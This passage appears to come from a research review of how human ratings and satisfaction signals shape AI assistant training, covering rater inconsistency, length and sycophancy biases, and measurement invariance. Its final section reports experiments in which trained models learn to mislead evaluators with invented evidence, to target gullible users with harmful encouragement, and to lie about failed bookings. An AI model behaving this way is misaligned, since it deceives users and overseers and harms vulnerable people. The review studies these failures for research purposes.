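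Both percentages include some differences that a careful rater might well produce. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies; the replies in the other pairs differed at least slightly. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that the researchers expected to affect the score, such as whether a request for a story about cruelty to a cat asked for graphic injuries. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored the worse prompt higher, as expected. Leaving those out lowers the PluriHarms figure to about 20%. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In a robustness check of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% were inconsistent.

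The cleanest evidence comes from the 44 cases in the table, where one person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand and classified all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of their criteria, which partly explains this pattern. They also looked only at inconsistent pairs, so their results show that such ratings occur but not how common they are.

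The greeting's scores may instead have varied because PRISM participants scored replies side by side. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three worse replies and 10 next to three livelier ones. If so, the rater had a preference, but each score was relative to the other replies on the screen. A reward model trained on comparisons could still learn from these scores, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores.

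Wording had a large effect on some people's ratings. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps were much rarer for a pair of questions about Goldman Sachs executives' education (5%) than for the reactor pair (24%). Some raters may not have known enough about reactors to see that the two requests matched.

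Inconsistency could also bias what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio, the variance of the person's scores within a theme such as self-harm divided by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored content 13 points more harmful on average, and the ratio correlated −0.65 with a rater's mean harm score. Random noise would not shift scores in one direction. In simulated panels of five, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

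The consistent raters were not necessarily right. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 gets a perfect ratio, while one who distinguishes a worried question from a request for instructions looks less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The paper argues against relying on a richer statistical model to absorb the noise, because a score with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a score that depends on wording, and ordinary noise models cope badly with a lean towards leniency. It also rejects inattention as the explanation, since the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistencies. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add $250 to the cost. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows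 how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models.

### Confidence, accuracy and length

A perfectly consistent rater may still respond to the wrong thing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while false statements and statements that misreported the material in the request lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in a reply when the researchers showed it under the wrong prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A bad overall impression had evidently influenced the judgement of factual accuracy, as it influenced specific judgements in the ratings of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske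 discussed.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive replies. The cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more in them. Across all replies, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, though better replies may also have sounded more assertive.

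Newer studies find that a confident tone alone does little to raise ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM replies rated by 1,396 people and found that cautions and caveats made almost no difference to the score. Kirk and colleagues scored replies for opinionatedness (willingness to commit to a position) and found no effect on ratings after accounting for length and other traits. Neither study checked whether raters overlook errors in confident replies, the more worrying of the 2023 findings. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points to a similar problem in how much people rely on a model, rather than how they rate it.

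Length had a much stronger association with ratings. Chen and colleagues split each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{conversation} + \text{model} + \text{position} + \sum_k \beta_k z_k + \text{error}$$

The conversation term absorbs everything that the replies in one conversation share, including the prompt and the person. The model and position terms allow for which model wrote the reply and where it stood on the screen. Each *z* is a feature of the reply, measured in standard deviations, so its β gives the difference in score that goes with one standard deviation more of that feature:

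| Feature of the reply | Points on the 100-point scale | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 | Yes, helpfulness and relevance |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Few defects, such as cut-off text | +1.58 | Yes, coherence |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 | Yes, safety |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | No |

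Kirk and colleagues found the same preference for longer replies two years later. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants, who each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied by 1.57 the odds that the participant chose it. Among replies of equal length, ratings rose most with specific, tailored content, by 4.9 points for each step on a ten-point scale. They also rose with sycophancy (2.3 points) and with attempts to act like a friend (1.1 points), so training on these ratings would reward both. A language model scored the replies for these traits.

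The preference for longer replies could be a sound response to extra information, a bias, or some of each. With a 50-word limit, a slightly longer reply may say more, and participants in Chen and colleagues' data regarded longer replies as more factual and informative. Neither study established whether those replies were more accurate.

### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants scored helpfulness and factual accuracy as the most important qualities in an AI, at about 89 out of 100 each. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings, and found that the result depended on how the researchers measured the quality.

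The first measure of each quality was a simple property of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factual accuracy. With these measures, people whose stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave it no more weight in their ratings (a difference of 0.00 rating points). The difference was 0.33 points with the second measure, which combined twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' own descriptions of the replies. It was 0.85 points with the third, which was other participants' average opinion of the model that had written the reply.

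The first measure, a count of numbers and capitalised words, has almost no relation to whether readers find a reply factual. This partly explains the apparent gap between what people said they valued and how they rated replies. A researcher who had used only that measure might have concluded that people do not know what they value. The third measure also has faults. It describes models rather than individual replies, and the 21 models' reputations for different qualities correlated at 0.92 on average. When Chen and colleagues removed the effect of the models' general reputation, the match between priorities and ratings weakened but did not disappear.

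Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the abstract qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. Even so, personal information of any kind helped little in predicting which of two replies someone would rate higher. The best source raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from a baseline of 65.8%, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points.

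The form of the question also matters. After each set of conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate the four models and to rank them, and the highest-rated model came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time. The highest-rated model was also the one people would pay most for in 72.3% of cases. Explicit judgements and behaviour, such as which model a person addressed first or wrote to most, agreed on the favourite in only 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. People's general wishes looked steadier. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about the AI they wanted, 92% said that it still held, though it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement.

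Developers sometimes save money by using a language model in place of human raters. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations. Its rankings closely matched the four models' overall popularity, but it picked the individual participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time. It also favoured whichever model came first in its input, a bias the human raters did not show.

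### Satisfaction inferred from behaviour

Most users of deployed assistants never rate anything. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and it was often as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 people to find out why. Some had given up because the assistant kept losing track of the goal. Others found its answers too much work to check, could not explain what was wrong, or gave too little detail to be useful. Several accepted a poor answer under time pressure and fixed it themselves, which looks much like satisfaction in a log. In a test with 20 people, an interface designed around these obstacles drew more frequent and better feedback than ChatGPT's.

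Researchers have tried to predict satisfaction from the course of a conversation. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, represent each message as a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together. Their method, TRACE, uses the path through this space and the timing of the turns to track whether the assistant repeats itself, how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, and how long the pauses last. They trained it on about 2,100 conversations that users had rated for satisfaction on a five-point scale. It then picked the higher-rated of two conversations 68.2% of the time without using the text directly. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70.0% of the time, and combining the two methods raised accuracy to 80.2%.

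The signs of a good conversation varied with the task. Users tended to be less satisfied when troubleshooting conversations drifted from the goal, but drift had little bearing on their satisfaction with brainstorming. Gooding and Grefenstette propose TRACE as a reward for training, but they tested it only as a predictor of users' ratings. If those ratings favour flattery, TRACE may favour it too. Training an assistant on TRACE could also break the link between a conversation's path and the user's satisfaction. For example, an assistant that varied its apologies would repeat itself less without solving the user's problem.

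The same action can indicate either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above their results. In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a linked page counts as a sign of satisfaction. When the links appear below an AI overview, it may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it answered well and made the user curious to learn more.

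On 1,318 test queries from a commercial search engine, a fixed rule based on reading time correlated at 0.29 with users' reported satisfaction, and a rule based on clicks and reworded queries correlated at 0.18. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to interpret each user action using the query, the summary and the pages involved. This raised the correlation to 0.46, which still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in reported satisfaction.

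They also compared satisfaction with four automatic scores of whether a summary was faithful to its sources, and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.08. Either those scores are poor measures of faithfulness, or people are about as satisfied with an unfaithful summary as with a faithful one. The second explanation would fit what Hosking and colleagues found about factual errors, since few people check the summaries they read.

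### Repeatable ratings and later benefit

Consistency checks reveal random error in a rating but not steady bias, because a rater who favors flattery once will probably favor it again. Comparing ratings with features of the replies shows which features go with higher scores, but not whether those features helped the user.

None of these studies compared ratings with what happened to users afterwards. Kirk and colleagues returned to the same people after two years, but asked them about AI rather than how their lives had gone. They note that their experiment does not address long-term effects. The user who was thinking of resigning might rate the encouraging reply 95 on two separate evenings. That would look like a genuine preference by the standards of Ghafouri and colleagues, and may well be one, but it would not show that the advice was good.

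## Whether a rating means the same thing in different populations

A developer who pools ratings from Brazil and India to train a reward model, or compares average satisfaction between the two countries, assumes that an 80 means the same in both. This assumption is called measurement invariance. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistency checks cannot test it. Asking a rater the same question twice shows only whether that person is consistent, so the developer has to compare groups.

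### The multi-group factor model

Suppose raters score each reply on several questions, such as "It answered my question" and "I could act on it". The standard model supposes that one hidden quality, the helpfulness of the reply, lies behind all the answers:

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Here *x* is the score that reply *i* gets on question *j* from a rater in group *g*, and η is the reply's helpfulness, with the average reply at zero. The loading λ is how many points the score rises when helpfulness rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the score an average reply gets, so it reflects how generously the group rates overall. The error ε covers everything else. In most psychological research, *i* is a person and η is a trait such as anxiety, but the algebra is the same.

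Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines a measure as invariant if the distribution of scores at any given level of the construct is the same in every group. If we already know how helpful a reply is, learning which group the rater belongs to should not change our prediction of its score. Researchers test for invariance in steps, each adding a restriction and permitting a further comparison.

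| Level | What must be equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the construct | None between scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Changes, correlations and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Individual scores as they stand |

If metric invariance fails, improvements in ratings are not comparable across populations. Suppose an update makes replies one unit more helpful everywhere, but the loading is 1 in France and 0.5 in India. Ratings rise by one point in France and half a point in India, and the developer wrongly concludes that French users gained twice as much. If the loadings match and only the intercepts differ, the developer can compare the improvements but not the averages. For example, French replies might average 4.2 and Indian replies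 3.7 even though both are equally helpful.

Researchers test a level by adding its restriction to the model and checking whether the model fits the data clearly worse. They commonly reject the level if the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, drops by more than 0.01. Vandenberg and Lance (2000), in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature*, called such tests a logical prerequisite for comparing groups and noted that organisational researchers rarely ran them.

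The tests cannot detect a bias that raises every intercept in one group in proportion to its loading, because the scores are exactly what they would be if η were higher in that group. Raters who are generous in this way on every question look the same as raters who received better replies. Developers can get round this more easily than psychologists, who cannot give two groups of people the same level of anxiety. If two groups of raters score the same replies, any overall gap must come from the raters.

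### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning if people from different groups answer it differently even when they have the same level of the construct. Researchers look for this by matching people on their answers to the other questions and comparing their answers to the one under study. A gap that is the same at every level of the construct is a difference in intercepts, while one that widens or narrows as the level changes is a difference in loadings. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, a study of job training, describes a difference in intercepts as a group norm that leads members to rate systematically higher or lower.

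When a score means different things in different groups, Meredith argues that the cause is probably a second hidden variable, irrelevant to the tester's purpose, on which the groups differ. He analysed twelve mental tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A model with three abilities fitted well only if it also allowed men and women to differ on particular tests, such as arithmetic and mentally rotating cards. Men did better on a test of general information, almost certainly because these men had more education. When Meredith pooled the sexes, a fourth factor appeared that made sense only to someone who knew it represented sex differences.

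Pooled ratings of AI replies can contain a similar factor that reflects who did the rating. An analyst might notice this factor and set it aside, but a standard reward model has only one output, so whatever it learns about the raters' group goes into the same score as helpfulness.

### What pairwise comparison removes

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. Some people agree with most statements, some choose the ends of the scale and others keep to the middle. Researchers have long reported that East Asian respondents favour the middle more than North Americans do. Developers can avoid much of the effect of response styles by asking raters which of two replies is better. If a rater adds a point to every score, the difference between the two replies stays the same.

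A group's liking for a particular feature does not cancel, because one reply may have more of that feature than the other. Suppose two groups both find reply A more helpful than reply B, at 0.6 against 0.4, but B is more formal and the second group adds 0.5 for formality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chances of choosing A are

$$\begin{aligned} P_1 &= \sigma(0.6 - 0.4) = 55.0\% \\ P_2 &= \sigma(0.6 - 0.9) = 42.6\% \end{aligned}$$

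If each group supplies half of the comparisons, A wins 48.8% of them, so the reward model ranks B first even though both groups find A more helpful. B ranks first once the second group supplies just over 40% of the comparisons. Training would then make replies more formal for everyone.

Collecting choices also doesn't remove differences in loadings, meaning how closely each group's answers follow its opinions. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and the first finds A better by 0.2 while the second finds B better by 0.2. If the second group's choices follow its opinion three times as closely, its members choose A 35.4% of the time, against 55.0% in the first group, and the pooled figure is 45.2%. The reward model therefore scores B higher, even though the two groups' opinions are equally strong.

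### Safety ratings and choices in five countries

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data that can separate differences between raters from differences between replies. In the more balanced of its two sets, 104 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe.

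Within ethnic groups, inter-rater reliability was highest among Latine raters, but the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was highest among White raters. Neither measure of agreement tests invariance, because two groups could each agree perfectly among themselves while applying different standards.

The comparison with experts comes closer to such a test. The majority verdict differed from the safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. Random error around a shared standard would probably have produced a more even split, so the experts seem to have had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe. They may also have been judging something else, since they came from the team that writes the rating guidelines and may have looked for policy breaches while the other raters looked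 for danger.

Preferences about everyday replies vary widely too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. For most prompts, two of the replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was a language model's default. The values came from two dimensions of the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

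In every country the typical person scored near the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values, so nationality is a poor guide to what an individual prefers. By contrast, almost all the English replies from 21 language models were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model.

Some of the spread among people may be noise. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices at most. Someone who picked at random among the three written replies would often score 0.35 or 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 and look mildly traditional or mildly secular. Correlating people's scores on one half of the prompts with their scores on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects stable preferences.

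Zhang and colleagues also show how a dataset can hide differences between groups. In 60–80% of cases, none of a language model's four replies expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values. Raters who would prefer such a reply can't choose it, so their choices look like everyone else's. In the formality example, a dataset without formal replies would make the two groups appear to agree.

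The remedy was to ask one model for four replies that represent diverse values. This raised the share of reply sets that included a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. With ordinary candidates, including the replies from 21 models in PRISM, fine-tuning a model towards a chosen value barely worked. With the varied candidates, the tuned model's replies matched the chosen value better than the original model's did in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. A language model chose between the replies in this experiment, so the results show what a model can learn from such a dataset but aren't evidence of what people want.

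Zhang and colleagues then used varied candidate replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts.

The main analyses of DICES and Community Alignment describe differences between raters but don't formally test invariance, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency rather than invariance. Other datasets come close to what a formal test requires. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected ratings from people of known political leanings, who scored replies on five-point scales for helpfulness, toxicity, emotional awareness and two other qualities. But each quality had only one scale, and a factor model of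 helpfulness needs several questions about helpfulness.

### Wellbeing questionnaires

Researchers have tested questionnaires about people's lives much more thoroughly, and the results differ from scale to scale. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compared autistic teenagers with teenagers in general on a family of health questionnaires. The depression and positive affect scales reached scalar invariance, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages. The anger and psychological stress scales reached only metric invariance. They can serve as outcomes within either group, but a difference between the groups' averages could come from the questions rather than from a real difference in anger or stress.

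Comparisons between countries add the problem of translation. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show how to establish a common scale, which requires at least some questions to work alike in both places. *Help-seeking for mental health* found such a partial match between Italian and South Korean students, who answered six questions about the stigma they would feel in seeking help. Requiring equal loadings lowered the fit index by only 0.006, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.047. Three of the six intercepts differed, leaving three to anchor a cautious comparison of averages. A ten-question scale in the same study had a fit index of only 0.765 at the configural level, too low to support any comparison.

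A loneliness scale could fail in the same way. Where loneliness carries a stigma, people may avoid agreeing with a statement containing the word "lonely" but answer frankly when asked how many people they can confide in. A developer who compared countries using only the first item might wrongly conclude that an assistant's users were less lonely in countries where the stigma was stronger.

Some researchers dispute that failed tests show that groups understand the questions differently. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that a main cause of failure is that the scales have fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 in a group that averages 3, but only 0.87 in a group that averages 4.8. Answers near the top of the scale have less room to vary together, so the loadings can differ even if everyone understands the questions the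 same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, responded with a mathematical proof and an empirical example.

Whether arithmetic or culture causes a failed test matters more for explaining the failure than for using the ratings. If French users already rate an assistant 4.8 out of 5, an update can raise their average by at most 0.2, however much it helps them. A developer who compared that gain with a larger one in India would be misled in either case.

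### Different values or a different reading of the question

In the formality example, the bonus of 0.5 counted as an error. The second group might object that a formal reply is better for them, perhaps because a casual one is rude in their language. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe differences between raters as diversity instead of bias, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as values that a model should learn to serve. One of their examples is a person struggling with a loss, who might find comfort in either a religious or a secular reply.

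Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalisation if people value different things, and a better question if they understood the question differently. Choosing the wrong remedy does harm. If the second group took "helpful" to include "polite" but mainly wanted its problem solved, a personalised assistant would give it B, the less helpful reply. If the group does value formality, a question that excluded tone would lead the developer to ignore that preference.

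More ratings of the same kind cannot settle whether a rating means the same thing in different populations, so the developer needs other kinds of evidence. Meredith shows that a real difference between groups in something only one question measures may be indistinguishable from a bias in that question. Aroyo and colleagues also concede that separating sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design needs further work.

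One option is for the developer to split the question, asking which reply better solves the problem, which has the better tone, and which the rater would rather receive. If the second group picks A on the first question and B on the other two, its members agree with everyone else about the content but also care about tone. If the gap between the groups disappears when "solves the problem" replaces "helpful", the original wording probably caused it. Explanations also help, and 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment include one. For example, a rater might write that B "shows respect", which the developer couldn't learn from the choice alone.

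A developer can also rewrite A in a formal style. In the example, the second group would score the new version at 1.1, against 0.9 for the original B. The group would get the better content in the tone it likes, and the developer would not have to decide whether its preference for formality is a bias or a value. The conflict arose partly because the only formal reply available was also the less helpful one.

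Outcomes provide a further test. If people in the second group understand advice better when it is formal, or are more likely to follow good advice when it is formal, then formality makes replies more helpful to them. If they rate formal advice higher but gain nothing else from it, a developer can still offer it as a matter of taste, but should not count the higher rating as better help.

Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country, so the country is the wrong unit for personalisation even where values differ between countries. Personalising for individuals is also difficult. In PRISM, personal information barely improved predictions of which reply someone would prefer.

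### When users' standards change

A year of heavy use can change how a person rates. Wu, Li and Zumbo warn that researchers should never assume comparability without evidence, including when they compare the same respondents over time. For those comparisons, *g* in the factor model stands for the date instead of the country.

Suppose an update makes replies 10 points better on a 100-point scale, while users come to expect 10 points more. The average rating stays at 75, and the developer sees no improvement. To detect the change in standards, the developer can mix some of last year's replies in with the new ones. If users now give 65 to replies that once got 75, they have become stricter by 10 points. Showing old and new replies side by side also reveals the improvement, because the added strictness lowers both scores equally.

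As with formality, neither method accounts for a change in taste. People who have grown used to receiving finished work may start to give lower ratings to replies that explain how to do it, including old ones. This would reflect a change in what they want from the assistant rather than greater strictness in general, so a correction based on those replies would be wrong for other kinds of replies.

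Wellbeing surveys have a related problem, which researchers call adapted preferences. People who have long lived with hardship may lower their expectations and report that they are content. *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences* looked for this in two questionnaires about what people are able to do and be. Both reached at least scalar invariance in the groups tested. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who has lowered their expectations in every area of life would shift all their answers together, and an invariance test cannot detect that.

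Randomly assigning people to use an assistant does not remove the problem, because the assistant may change how they read the questions. After three months, people in the group with the assistant may count it as "someone" when they rate the statement "There is someone I can turn to", while the other group still thinks only of friends and family. The first group's score would then rise even if its members saw no more of other people than before. Researchers can guard against this by asking specifically about people, and by counting visits and calls as well as measuring feelings.

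## Training experiments: the same model under different rewards

Studies of raters show what influences a rating, but not what a model learns from it. To find that out, researchers have to train a model on one reward and compare it with the same model trained on another reward, or without one. The ideal experiment would train copies of one base model on satisfaction, task completion, engagement and long-term wellbeing, then follow the people who used each copy. None of the experiments below does all of this. Most compare one or two rewards on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several use language models in place of users.

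### Preference data that favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first analyzed comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Other things being equal, crowdworkers were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views, and also if it was truthful. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest.

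They then examined the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these choices. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to praise texts the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer such mistakes. The effect of a reward therefore also depends on the starting model and the optimisation method.

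In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a truthful one 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the truthful reply was a bare correction with no explanation, while the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but it still chose the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

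This evidence does not settle where sycophancy comes from. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and Shapira and colleagues describe the early evidence as mostly observational. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did so. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and preference optimisation, so the finding alone does not show that the raters caused the sycophancy.

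Researchers also measure sycophancy indirectly. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring it and noted that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it. A count of how often a model changes its answer after an objection can include both cases where the model is flattering the user and cases where it is treating the objection as evidence.

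### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval improves answers or only makes them look better. One model, built on Llama 2 7B, answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Another, built on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

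The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with each of two reward models. One predicted people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Programming problems had 34 tests on average, and the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdict (0.59) almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

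The evaluators in the main study were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
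| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain their poor performance. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

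Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, which improved correctness and made the models' wrong answers mislead people far less often. Of the experiments covered here, theirs comes closest to comparing a satisfaction reward with a completion reward on one base model. It also shows that completion rewards can fail in the same way as ratings. Passing two simple tests is a completion measure, but it underrepresents correctness so badly that training on it produced programs that only looked right.

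The evaluators had little time, and the researchers did not test whether experts given an hour would have been misled. But few users spend an hour checking a reply, so the evaluators may have had more time than users ordinarily take.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Users often reveal a good deal about themselves before giving a thumbs-up, whereas paid evaluators usually reveal little. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model might use that information. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to replies from Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. The researchers trained the assistant on these labels, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

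In one setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved of replies that supported this. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it lower when it admitted the error.

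Bad behaviour is unsurprising when every user rewards it, so the researchers made most of the users in the first setting sensible. Only 2% still approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the assistant. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility but differed from other users' descriptions in some other way.

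A developer might miss this because average approval would rise by only two percentage points even if the susceptible 2% went from never giving a thumbs-up to always giving one. Training can still produce that gain, since treating other users well doesn't reduce the model's reward. Measurement invariance has failed because a thumbs-up from a susceptible user doesn't mean the same thing as one from most other users, and the model can distinguish the two groups.

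With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not reveal the problem. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into training, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

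Several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. In the least realistic setting, users who took up a harmful habit on the assistant's advice always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding results over up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether counting more turns makes manipulation worse.

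### Rating advice after its consequences

The simulated users who approved of a false booking would presumably have withdrawn their thumbs-up at the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea and named it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main setting was a shopping assistant. A customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. Only the assistant can see the full specifications. Training then proceeds as follows:

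1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about the products and reads its replies.
2. The customer picks a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" reveals what follows, for example that the television is not 8K.
4. A simulated rater, who now knows the outcome, compares two such interactions and prefers one.
5. The researchers train the assistant on these preferences, just as they would in ordinary RLHF.

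The comparison model went through the same process without the third step. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer, the world and the rater. The assistants were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The argument for the method turns on whose beliefs the rating reflects. Let *s* be the state of the world, *z* the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and *U* the benefit that follows. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

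$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

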